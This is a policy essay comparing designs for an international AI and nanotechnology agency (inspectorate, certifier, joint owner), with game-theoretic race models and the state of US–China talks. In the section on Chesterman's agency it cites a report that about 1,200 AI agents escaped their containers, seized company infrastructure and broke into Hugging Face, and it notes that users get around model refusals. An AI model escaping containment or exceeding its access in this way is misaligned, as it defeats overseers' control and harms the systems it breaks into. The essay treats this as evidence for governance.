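This system would be harder for an AI agency to use. Companies hold the most advanced models, so the agency would have to decide whether a state counts as advanced because of its companies, its data centres or its chip factories. The ranking could also change between board meetings. More seriously, a treaty that needs two-thirds of the world's states to ratify each change could not keep its AI thresholds up to date. The thresholds should therefore be in an annex that the board can amend by vote, and the treaty itself should set out only the board's powers and the limits on them.

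Funding is another weakness. IAEA members pay for the agency on a scale based on the UN's, and a member loses its vote only when it owes two full years of contributions. In May 2026 members owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of the regular budget for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). The agency has come to rely more on voluntary payments. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* reports that the United States has long been a major donor and China has become a significant one, and warns that such money can distort the balance of interests. An AI inspectorate would face a greater risk of this, because the states most able to pay for it would also have the most to inspect.

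### Chesterman's AI agency

Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modeled on the IAEA. It would begin with a bargain like the nuclear one, in which states without nuclear weapons received help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for giving up the bomb, while the nuclear powers kept their lead for the time being. Chesterman thought a similar exchange could satisfy both the leaders in AI and the states that want access to it.

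The agency would enforce a short list of prohibitions. States could not develop lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, or AI systems that pose a real risk of being uncontrollable. They would also have to stop anyone from deploying an AI system that nobody can trace to an owner, operator or manufacturer. Chesterman considered a register of all AI systems but thought it unworkable, since it might have to include every computer program. States would instead review progress towards general AI from time to time and decide whether research needed further limits.

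The agency would also collect information about rogue systems and coordinate the response to emergencies. Chesterman drew on the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which the Soviet authorities did not report at first. States then adopted a treaty requiring them to report nuclear accidents with cross-border effects. Chesterman expected something similar for AI, though probably only after the first emergency.

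Chesterman would give the new agency a small board of states, like the IAEA's. The IAEA is unusual in that a subset of its members, which meets five times a year, oversees its work and appoints its head. Chesterman believes this has made the IAEA more effective. Companies, academics and activists would have a say in the new agency, but its authority would come from governments.

Chesterman admitted that the comparison with nuclear weapons is imperfect, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide, and AI weapons would be neither. The data centres that train frontier models are closer to nuclear weapons in both respects. Chesterman also thought that agreement would be difficult while AI had done nothing comparable to Hiroshima. AI still has not, but the evidence of danger is stronger than it was in 2021. Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, describes how about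 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their containers in spring 2026, took over part of the company's infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models.

Deciding what the inspectors would measure is a harder problem. IAEA inspectors account for quantities of uranium and plutonium. Inspectors would have no such quantity to check when deciding whether a model is "uncontrollable", and two competent inspectors could disagree. An agency of this kind would need compute thresholds like those in the MIRI draft as well as Chesterman's prohibitions.

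### A certifier that judges governments

A certifier avoids this problem by examining countries' laws and regulators. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack, 2023) outlines a body that would certify whether countries, rather than companies or individual AI projects, comply with international standards for civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Certification could require a country to apply these trade rules, so that members would have to enforce the system against outsiders. The plan leaves out military AI, partly because civilian AI appears to be more advanced, according to *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024).

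Aviation already works in much the same way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US aviation regulator concludes that a country's oversight falls below the international standard, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. Access to large markets gives states enough reason to comply that the UN agency doesn't need the power to punish them.

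Trager's 2026 article relies more on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which combats money laundering and terrorist financing. The G7 created it in 1989 without a treaty, through a short paragraph in a summit declaration. The FATF sets standards and assesses whether each country's laws and regulators meet them, but it doesn't inspect banks. It puts countries that fail on a "grey" or "black" list, and its members have to apply extra checks to transactions with blacklisted countries.

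Banks help enforce the blacklist kept by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). A bank that mishandles a risky client can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars, so many stop doing business in blacklisted countries. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

Trager's AI body could also start with a declaration by a summit or a meeting of ministers, perhaps within months. Its standards might require states to ban models that pose serious biological risks, make companies accept outside safety evaluations, and allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. The body would receive data from firms that supply computing power and, under agreements, from leading developers. It could also revise its standards quickly, as the FATF did when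 it adopted new rules on the financing of terrorism within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

This is the least intrusive of the three forms and the easiest to set up, but also the easiest to satisfy on paper. Trager points out that anyone can check whether a country has adopted a standard, because its laws are public. It is much harder to see whether officials apply those laws. The FATF ran into this difficulty, and since 2013 it has assessed how effective a country's system is separately from whether the right laws exist. An AI certifier would have to do the same from the start, and its assessors would need to include engineers as well as lawyers.

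The form's second limit is that its penalties work best against countries that depend on everyone else. Banks obey the FATF because they cannot do without dollars. In AI, the conduct of the United States and China matters most, and few governments could withstand the consequences of blacklisting either. Trager replies that smaller countries control essential parts of the supply chain, such as the Dutch machines for making advanced chips. This gives them some influence over both leaders, but they would have to be willing to use it against their largest ally or customer.

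The penalties also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Trager notes that grey-listing raises costs and cuts investment for the whole country. A poor country where nobody builds frontier models could be put on an AI blacklist because its government had failed to set up a regulator for them, and could then lose access to medical and educational software.

For molecular manufacturing, certification could begin before there is anything to inspect. Assessors could ask whether a state's law requires a licence for machines that can make working parts for other machines of the same kind. Adding this question would take almost no extra work, and it would help bring the nanotechnology rulebook into national law before any laboratory needed it.

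### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution created a commission to find ways of eliminating atomic weapons while letting every nation benefit from atomic energy. Five months later the United States, Britain and Canada proposed what became known as the Baruch Plan, after Bernard Baruch, the US delegate who presented it. According to Chesterman, the plan would have given a new international organisation exclusive control of atomic power, from the ownership of raw materials to the operation of power plants.

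The plan was based on the view that inspection alone would not be enough. If states ran their own uranium mines and reactors, inspectors would have to prove that a legal activity had an illegal purpose. Giving the international authority the sole right to run them would make any national uranium plant a breach in itself. Baruch also insisted that no state be able to use a veto to escape punishment for a breach.

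The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. Much of the disagreement was about the order of the steps. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working, but the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and hand over its materials before then. Moscow wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first. It also refused to give up its veto, because the United States and its allies would have had a majority in the new body. Both governments had a point. A ban without controls would have been worth little, since the Soviet Union was working on its own bomb, which it tested in 1949. But even if the United States had destroyed all its bombs, its scientists would still have known how to build more.

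Mayhew recounts that the commission went on debating for six years, mostly about how much access inspectors should have and what they could measure. The UN dissolved it in 1952. President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" proposal, which led to the IAEA, took the opposite approach of spreading nuclear technology widely in return for promises to use it peacefully.

The IAEA's Statute kept part of the older idea of joint ownership. The agency may hold nuclear material that members provide and run its own facilities. It must spread its stocks around the world so that no country or region holds a large amount. Any international agency that owned something dangerous would need a similar rule, because if it kept everything at one site, whoever seized that site would get all of it.

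### A shared AI laboratory

Proposals for joint ownership of AI often take their name from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that its member states fund and govern together. In a mild version, states would pay for a common laboratory to do safety research and test models, while companies continued their own work. The strictest version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023. It would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits and ban all other advanced AI development, but would not restrict narrow AI systems.

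A single developer would have no rival to race against, so it could take as long over safety as it needed. Inspectors would also have a clearer task, because any large training run outside the laboratory would be a breach, whatever its purpose, as with uranium plants under Baruch's plan.

CERN is a poor guide to the difficult parts, however. Its founding convention forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory with the world's most capable AI would have to keep its trained parameters secret, and its work would have obvious military value, whatever its charter said. It would also cost far more. Chesterman put the IAEA's entire budget at about $700 million in 2021, while a single large AI data centre costs billions.

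The consortium proposal also faces the same obstacle as the Baruch Plan. In 1946 one state had the bomb and another was close behind, and neither would give up its position first. The United States and China are in a similar situation today, and they would also have to expropriate or compensate some of the world's most valuable companies. The proposal sets aside the question of political feasibility.

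Chesterman mentions one case in which the world did settle on a few custodians. After smallpox was eradicated in 1980, laboratories destroyed all known stocks of the virus except for small quantities at two reference laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. These two had the most secure storage, but the choice also reflected Cold War politics. The arrangement was possible because the virus had almost no commercial value and few laboratories held it, neither of which is true of frontier AI.

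### Restricted nanofactories

The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a small US policy group that Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix founded in 2002, proposed that a single international programme own molecular manufacturing technology and develop the first desktop molecular factory, or nanofactory. The programme would then distribute restricted copies widely. Each copy would make only products whose designs a central administration had approved, and it would stop working if someone tampered with it. Owners could not use it to make an unrestricted factory.

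The generosity was important to the plan. If people everywhere could make cheap goods with a restricted machine, few would have a lawful reason to develop an unrestricted one, and a government that still ran its own programme would look suspicious.

AI companies already use a version of this idea. When they sell access to a model over the internet, customers can use it without holding its parameters, and the company can refuse dangerous requests. Users have repeatedly found ways around these refusals, and nanofactory owners might do the same with their machines' restrictions. An AI company can correct the fault on its own computers, but a nanofactory would sit in someone's home. If one owner defeated its restrictions and made an unrestricted copy, that copy could make others, and no later correction to the official design would reach them.

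The plan would also give one administration a great deal of power. Because it would approve every design, it could stop a country from making spare parts, medicines or printing equipment, and it would know what every household made. The plan depends on the international programme finishing first, because a state that already had its own factory would have little reason to accept a restricted one.

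The best argument for discussing joint ownership of molecular manufacturing early is that nobody has a molecular factory yet, so states would be promising to share something none of them owns. They have far more to lose by sharing frontier AI. But no government is likely to pay for a joint programme while the chemistry is still at the stage of single reactions, and by the time it looks promising, somebody may be ahead. A cheaper step would be to agree now that any machine able to build most of its own parts will come under joint ownership, whoever builds the first one.

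### Votes, staff and secrets

| | Inspectorate | Certifier | Joint owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A board with seats for leading states and one vote each | Member governments, by consensus in the FATF | An international authority, with no veto over punishment in Baruch's version |
| Who pays | Member states, through annual dues and voluntary payments | Member governments, at low cost | Member governments, at the cost of a whole laboratory or industry |
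| Who has access | Foreign inspectors, at agreed sites | Assessors, to laws, regulators and some company data | The authority's own staff, who run the sites |
| Who holds the secrets | The state or company, though inspectors see some | The company and its national regulator | The authority |
| Likeliest failure | A state refuses access or money | Good laws that nobody applies | The leading states never hand anything over |

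Consensus gives every FATF member a veto, which makes the rules acceptable to those who adopt them. It would be a poor way to decide whether the United States or China had broken an AI agreement, since the accused could block the finding. The IAEA's simple majority avoids that problem but could subject the leading states to rules they don't want, so they would probably stay out. It would make sense to separate making rules from judging violations. Each of the states with the most advanced AI could have the power to block a new rule, while a majority of the board, excluding the accused state, would decide whether a state had broken an existing one. The leading states would still object to having violations decided by majority vote, but they would know in advance which rules they could be judged by.

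An AI agency would struggle to hire experts, because the people who understand frontier models work mostly for a few companies, at salaries that no international body can match. The agency would have to borrow experts and keep them from ruling on their former employers. The International Civil Aviation Organization draws on industry expertise through technical panels, which advise on standards while states make the decisions. An AI agency could also copy two IAEA rules, which bar staff from taking instructions from any government and put competence and integrity ahead of geographical balance in hiring. For nanotechnology, a few chemists and microscopists would be enough for now.

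The need to protect secrets may limit which forms of agency are possible. Chatham House, a British think tank, judges that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights (a model's trained parameters) and training processes. The IAEA's staff have a legal duty not to disclose industrial secrets, but that duty protects a file less well than a reactor, because an inspector could copy the file and take it away. Chesterman notes that states resisted even an IAEA database of nuclear materials because it might reveal commercial information, or make them liable if terrorists used their material.

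A certifier asks for the fewest secrets, which is a strong reason to start with one, though it need not be the only body. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts several overlapping institutions, because the problems and the parties are too varied for one. That is probably right about AI as a whole, which includes privacy, copyright and many other issues unrelated to catastrophe. For the narrower task of preventing catastrophic uses, one agency could certify, inspect and own. It would certify every member's laws and send inspectors only to the few sites able to train frontier models. It would take ownership only of a self-copying factory, if someone built one.

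### The case against a powerful agency

Some critics reject global control in any form. In *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, Lerner (2018), a law professor at George Mason University, reads the Bible story as a warning. The builders wanted safety from another flood, and Lerner sees their dispersal as a benefit to humanity. Lerner argues that supporters of global governance exaggerate the gains from cooperation and overlook its drawbacks. Separate states can try different answers, so one mistake does not affect everyone, and their governments answer to their people more directly than an international body does. Lerner's most serious objection is that a global sovereign with modern technology and a "crusading faith to save Mankind" would threaten humanity more than any nation-state.

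Whether separate national efforts help depends on the threat. Several countries looking for asteroids will find more of them than one country would, and if one programme fails the others carry on. With general AI or self-copying machines, each separate attempt to build the technology adds another chance of a disaster that could affect everyone. Duplication is still valuable in monitoring, because a second inspector can catch what the first missed or concealed. An agency should therefore leave states free to run their own checks and publish what they find.

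Lerner is right that citizens can vote out their government but not a Director General. People in other countries, though, have no vote on the risks that government takes with AI. An international board gives their governments at least some say.

The fear of a global sovereign applies to some proposals far more than others. Chesterman points out that the IAEA, with about 2,500 staff, was less than a quarter of the size of Tokyo's fire department. A body like that, with no troops and a budget that members can withhold, could not rule anyone. The sole owner of the world's most capable AI might be able to, and so might an administration that controlled every nanofactory. Lerner's objection is very strong in these cases and should count heavily against any joint owner with a monopoly, even a well-intentioned one.

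Adam Thierer makes a more practical case in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for R Street, a US think tank that favours free markets. Thierer considers a worldwide regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will stop developing its algorithms while its adversaries advance theirs. Action against one existential risk can also create another, including war. Thierer accepts that treaties can deal with some malicious uses, but would rely mainly on constant communication between countries and on "soft law", meaning informal rules and norms. Meanwhile, the United States would make sure that it matched its adversaries' capabilities.

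Thierer's objection is strongest against a ban on frontier development, which would sacrifice the most innovation and require the most from rivals. It is weaker against a certifier. The FATF began as an informal body with no treaty, which is close to what Thierer recommends, and countries that ignore its standards now face serious consequences, so soft law can gain real force. If every major power follows Thierer's advice to keep pace with its adversaries, they will be in an arms race restrained only by norms.

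Surveillance is a more lasting worry, and its seriousness depends on how many places an agency has to monitor. Monitoring a few dozen large data centres would intrude very little on ordinary life. But as algorithms improve, the MIRI draft's limit on unmonitored chips may have to fall to the level of a home computer within a few years. Desktop nanofactories would present the same problem. The agency could then enforce its rules only by observing what people did at home, and a government could use the same equipment to find dissidents. The agency's original mandate should not allow it to monitor homes. If its thresholds ever fell that far, states would have to decide openly whether the danger justified the intrusion.

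### Checks on the agency

Hughes saw open societies as part of the answer, because where journalists, courts and independent scientists can examine what goes on, an agency needs less surveillance of its own and outsiders can expose its abuses. This argument has some force for governments, but less for frontier AI companies, which keep their most important work secret even in the most open countries. It has none for a closed state with a seat on the agency's board. The founding treaty therefore has to provide the safeguards that openness can't.

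Audit is the easiest check to provide. India's auditor general examined the IAEA's accounts for 2025 and approved them without reservation. The auditor also reviewed the agency's performance, and the European Union noted that the agency accepted all the recommendations. Such audits cover money and management but do not test whether inspectors treated states alike, so an AI agency would also need reviewers with access to its case files. The IAEA's Statute provides a useful precedent by requiring inspectors to check the agency's own operations for safety and for military use.

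A narrow mandate matters more than an audit, because nobody can abuse a power the agency doesn't have. The treaty could limit inspectors to named types of site and forbid them to share what they learn for use in tax, immigration or ordinary criminal cases. It could also assign different people to write the rules and to investigate breaches.

An AI agency would need more judicial review than the IAEA's rules provide. States can take disputes over the IAEA Statute to the International Court of Justice, and the IAEA's Board can ask the court for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly has authorised it. Companies and individuals can do neither. This has rarely mattered because the IAEA deals almost entirely with states, but an AI agency that halted a training run would cause a private company large losses. The company should be able to go to an independent tribunal within days, with judges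 cleared to see secret evidence. The halt should stay in force during the hearing, because a tribunal cannot recall a model that has escaped.

As a less formal remedy, Chesterman suggests that national governments create an AI ombudsperson who could investigate complaints, open inquiries on their own initiative and see privileged documents. The ombudsperson's recommendations would not be binding, but a body that rejected them would have to give reasons. The same office would suit an international agency, especially for people who cannot afford to bring a case.

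Expiry clauses can keep powers from outlasting their purpose. The IAEA's Statute has none, although it allows members to call a general review and to withdraw. The FATF had a fixed-term mandate, which ministers repeatedly renewed over three decades before making it permanent in 2019. Its record shows that a body can work well under a deadline, but also that governments may drop the deadline once they are used to the body.

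Setting a date for the whole agency to expire would be dangerous, because one state could hold up the renewal and bargain for concessions while the controls lapsed. Separate expiry dates for the most intrusive powers would be safer. An emergency order to stop a training run might end after thirty days unless the board confirmed it. The power to inspect small sites might end after five years unless two-thirds of the members voted to keep it. The basic duty to declare large data centres would have no end date.

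## Why competing states hold back

An agency has only the powers that states give it, and the two states that matter most for general AI, the United States and China, are rivals. Both would suffer in an AI catastrophe, and the leaders of both say they want the technology to be safe, but neither state has agreed to limit what it builds. A simple model shows how this can happen even when both governments understand the danger.

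### A model of two states

Suppose that two equal states can each either hold back from a dangerous technology or race to develop it. If both hold back, each scores 0. A state that races alone gains a lead worth V, but it also creates a probability p of a disaster that costs each state D. Its expected score is

V − pD

Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if pD is at least V. Otherwise, each state would do better to race while the other held back.

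Suppose a state's gain from breaking the agreement, V, is 10, and its loss in a disaster, D, is 100. If the probability of disaster, p, is 0.05, the expected loss is 5, so a state that breaks the agreement has a net gain of 5. If p is 0.15, the expected loss is 15, and the same state has a net loss of 5. It breaks even when p is 0.1.

This calculation assumes that the rival is holding back. If the rival is already racing, a state that holds back still faces the risk the rival creates, and it also loses some amount L by falling behind. If it races too, it avoids that loss but adds a further probability r of disaster. Racing is then better whenever rD is less than L. With p at 0.15, L at 10 and r at 0.05, the state's expected scores are as follows.

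| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −25 |
| State races | −5 | −20 |

The game has two stable outcomes. If both states hold back, neither gains by starting to race. If both race, neither gains by stopping, although each is 20 points worse off than under mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. With p at 0.05 and the other values unchanged, racing is better whatever the rival does, so trust cannot lead the states to hold back. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma.

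In the stag hunt, trust decides the outcome. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability t should also hold back if

t(pD − V) ≥ (1 − t)(L − rD)

With the values in the table, t has to be at least 50%. If p is only 0.11, t has to be at least 83%. If p is 0.15 but the loss from falling behind is 40 instead of 10, t has to be about 88%.

The result also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If each project could independently cause a disaster, r would be p(1 − p), or about 0.13. Joining the race would then add about 13 in risk, so a state that valued L at 10 should hold back even while its rival raced. A government that expected a victorious rival to dominate it would probably put L much higher.

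Nobody knows the true values, so each government acts on its own estimates. If one estimates p at 0.05 and the other at 0.15, the first will race and the second may then follow. An agency could help by showing each state that the other was complying, which would raise t, and by giving both the same evidence about p. Threats to sabotage a rival's project would instead reduce V.

### How competition erodes safety

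The two-state model treats the danger of a race as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the danger depends on the precautions competitors choose. In it, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to finish first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

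Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, so when μ is high, a team gains little by cutting precautions.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk for nothing. These two effects balance when

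s = μ / (en)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Precautions therefore fall as teams become more numerous or more hostile.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
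|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has to gamble to have any chance of winning. When every team's capability is public, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so it takes large risks when the second team is close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on that enmity and on how much skill matters.

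More teams usually increase the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. This strengthens the safety case for a shared AI laboratory.

The model makes the strong assumptions that the first team to succeed wins everything, that only that team's precautions matter, and that each team chooses its safety level once. Real companies release one AI system after another and can learn from failures. The model also describes teams rather than states, and a state may contain several teams. Even if the United States is far ahead of China, two American companies may be almost level, and that smaller gap could determine how careful each is.

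The result about information is awkward for an agency because its inspectors would learn how far each developer had got. It doesn't show that inspection is harmful, since none of the three cases includes an agreement to enforce, and Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach. The result is still a good reason for inspectors to report whether each state is within the limits without publishing how close each is to a breakthrough.

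### Arsenals that double

Molecular manufacturing could greatly increase the reward for racing. In Cold War strategy, an arms race is unstable if a state can gain a significant advantage by pulling ahead, and a crisis is unstable if a state can gain one by moving first. Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* that production by self-copying machines would make both arms races and crises unstable.

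If such machines double a state's arsenal every week, it grows 1,024-fold in ten weeks. A rival that starts one week late would have half as many weapons at every later date, and one that starts three weeks late would have an eighth.

A late start matters much less with ordinary factories. If two states each build 100 tanks a week and one starts two weeks late, the totals after ten weeks are 1,000 and 800. After a year, the late starter has 96% as many tanks as its rival. If arsenals instead keep doubling, the late starter remains behind by the same ratio until materials or energy run short.

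Gubrud thought a doubling time of fifteen minutes was possible, which would allow a thousandfold increase in two and a half hours, though early systems would probably be slower. Even weekly doubling would be too fast for most inspectorates. If inspectors took three weeks to find and confirm a secret build-up, a state that waited for their report would be outnumbered eight to one. Gubrud thought an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. In the two-state model, V and L would both be very large, and a state would need to be almost certain of its rival's restraint.

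Gubrud expected the build-up to make a first strike more tempting. Opposing forces would mingle in the oceans and in space, and as their numbers grew, they would be closer together and have less time to respond to an attack. Huge numbers of tiny sensors would detect missile submarines, which steadied the Cold War because they could hide and retaliate. States would also trade less if they could make whatever they needed at home. As IEET's *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* argues, they would then have less reason to stay on good terms.

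The argument has limits. A late starter with equal resources would catch up once both sides had used all their materials, if nobody had attacked by then. Gubrud also doubted that political leaders would dare attack a large nuclear arsenal, and expected nuclear weapons to remain a powerful deterrent until nanotechnology was very advanced.

The effect would be much weaker for AI without molecular manufacturing, because automated industry would grow more slowly. If it doubled once a year, a state that started a month late would be only about 6% behind. The greater danger from AI alone is a sudden advance in the quality of weapons, which Gubrud's arithmetic does not cover.

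Gubrud still thought that control was possible. Huge stocks of arms and the factories that make them are easier to monitor than research, and each state could let its treaty partners place monitoring equipment on its territory. Gubrud warned that states would abandon a weak system in a serious crisis, so they should set up controls while relations were peaceful.

### What inspection gives away

States that don't trust each other could use inspections to check that their rivals are holding back. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that states often refuse inspections because an inspector looking for forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are, how good they are and how to destroy them. An agreement therefore has to reveal enough to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

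In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. In each period, the secret effort costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. When the monitoring state relies on its own intelligence services, the first state will keep the agreement if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the amount the agreement saves both sides in arming and conflict, and it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward. G is the gain from having the new weapon compared with being caught and punished. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since cheating is revealed either when the weapon is ready or when the other state detects the attempt.

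The inequality sets a minimum for τ. Suppose S is 20, G is 100, k is 1 and δ is close enough to 1 to ignore. If λ is 0.1, the other state has to detect about 39% of failed attempts. If λ doubles to 0.2, the state has to detect about 94%. Technologies that make secret arming faster, as molecular manufacturing would and AI might, therefore require much closer monitoring.

Inspection can raise transparency (τ), but each state's need for security limits how much it can accept. If detecting cheating requires more transparency than that limit allows, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. They tested the theory on negotiations from three periods.

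| Negotiation | Means of checking | What inspection might expose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships between the world wars | Spies and press reports | No inspection needed | Treaties |
| Air and land forces between the world wars | Inspection | Britain's low stocks of war material | No treaty |
| Cold War limits on missiles in fixed silos | Satellites | No inspection needed | The SALT I agreements |
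| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | Inspection anywhere at any time | Permitted missiles, stealth technology and industrial processes | No treaty |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | Limited inspection | Little of military importance | The INF Treaty |
| Iraq's weapons programmes, 1990–2003 | Inspection of palaces and security offices | How to overthrow the government | No lasting agreement, then war |

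Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had also infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In recordings that US forces later captured, Saddam and senior officials discussed whether the latest inspection request would endanger the government. Many American officials took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons.

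The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce the problem. The United States gave up its demand for inspections anywhere at any time when it realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Under the later plan, inspectors would watch a single production site and use a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections might embarrass its armed forces but would hardly weaken them.

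Coe and Vaynman draw on internal records as well as public statements, so these cases are good evidence that leaders understood the problem and acted on it. The cases are weaker evidence of how often the problem prevents agreement. The arms races in the three periods account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the spending better inspections could have avoided.

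In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) instead argues that arms control fails because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its adversaries want to change it. Coe and Vaynman accept that rivals have conflicting aims, but reply that arming is expensive for everyone, so even hostile states could gain by agreeing in advance on what the stronger side would have won. This works if both sides have a rough idea of what winning is worth, but with general AI they may have no idea.

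For AI, the theory suggests that a limit on large data centres would be easier to agree than a limit on what runs inside them. Like battleships, large data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide. To check a training run, an inspector would have to work close to trade secrets and perhaps military systems. Limits on small nanotechnology laboratories would be even harder to agree, since Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be most intrusive when a capability is small, quick to produce and similar to civilian work.

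One solution they suggest is a third party that inspects both sides and reveals only whether each is complying. This is the strongest argument in their paper for an international agency. But both states have to believe that the agency will report cheating and that the other side's spies have not infiltrated it. The experience in Iraq gives any state that distrusts Washington a reason to suspect infiltration.

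### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. According to *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains this only in part. The two governments had already agreed on a way to check compliance, and the weapons had not become harder to count, but relations between the two countries had changed. The war plausibly made inspection more dangerous for Russia, because the United States was arming Ukraine, and this would fit the theory. But it also means that an inspection system can work for years and then fail for reasons unrelated to its design, as Gubrud expected of arms control in a crisis.

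President Trump wants a new nuclear arms treaty that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the US and Russian arsenals at more than 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China says the other two should make substantial cuts before asking it to accept limits. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but announced no limits.

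If states froze their arsenals today, China would have to accept a permanent disadvantage, so restraint would be worth less than 0 to it. The two-state model leaves out this problem because it gives both states the same score for holding back. Inspectors can't solve it, because the states disagree about the terms of the agreement.

### The US–China talks on AI

With AI, the leading state is the more reluctant one. During Xi Jinping's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of these agreements limits what either country can build. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting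 on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least one year, perhaps two. Asked about sharing, he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

That last remark is close to Coe and Vaynman's account, since Trump was refusing to be open in order to protect an advantage. Their account doesn't explain the refusal to slow down, because the United States would keep its lead if both countries stopped and inspectors could confirm it. Trump's position makes sense if the lead is likely to grow, or if China would carry on in secret. Some leaders may also think the danger is small.

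The model in *Racing to the Precipice* predicts that when capabilities are public, a team becomes more careful the further ahead it is. Trump instead treated the claimed American lead as a reason to keep going. This may be because American companies are also racing one another, so none of them can use the national lead to take more care over safety. The model may also underestimate how much leaders value a lead for its own sake.

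China's public position is more favourable to joint rules. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), from a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the two sides first discussed AI within their trade talks, before Xi's visit. When asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's account of Xi telling Trump in November that the two countries should work together to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. UA.News' *China urges against dividing countries into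 blocs in AI development* reports that the foreign ministry has also criticised closed blocs in AI.

These positions suit a country in second place. The United States would have less control over the rules at the UN than in a two-way negotiation, and a norm against closed blocs would count against American limits on chip exports. China's concern about safety may still be sincere, but these statements include no offer to limit its own models or to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a real inspection agreement.

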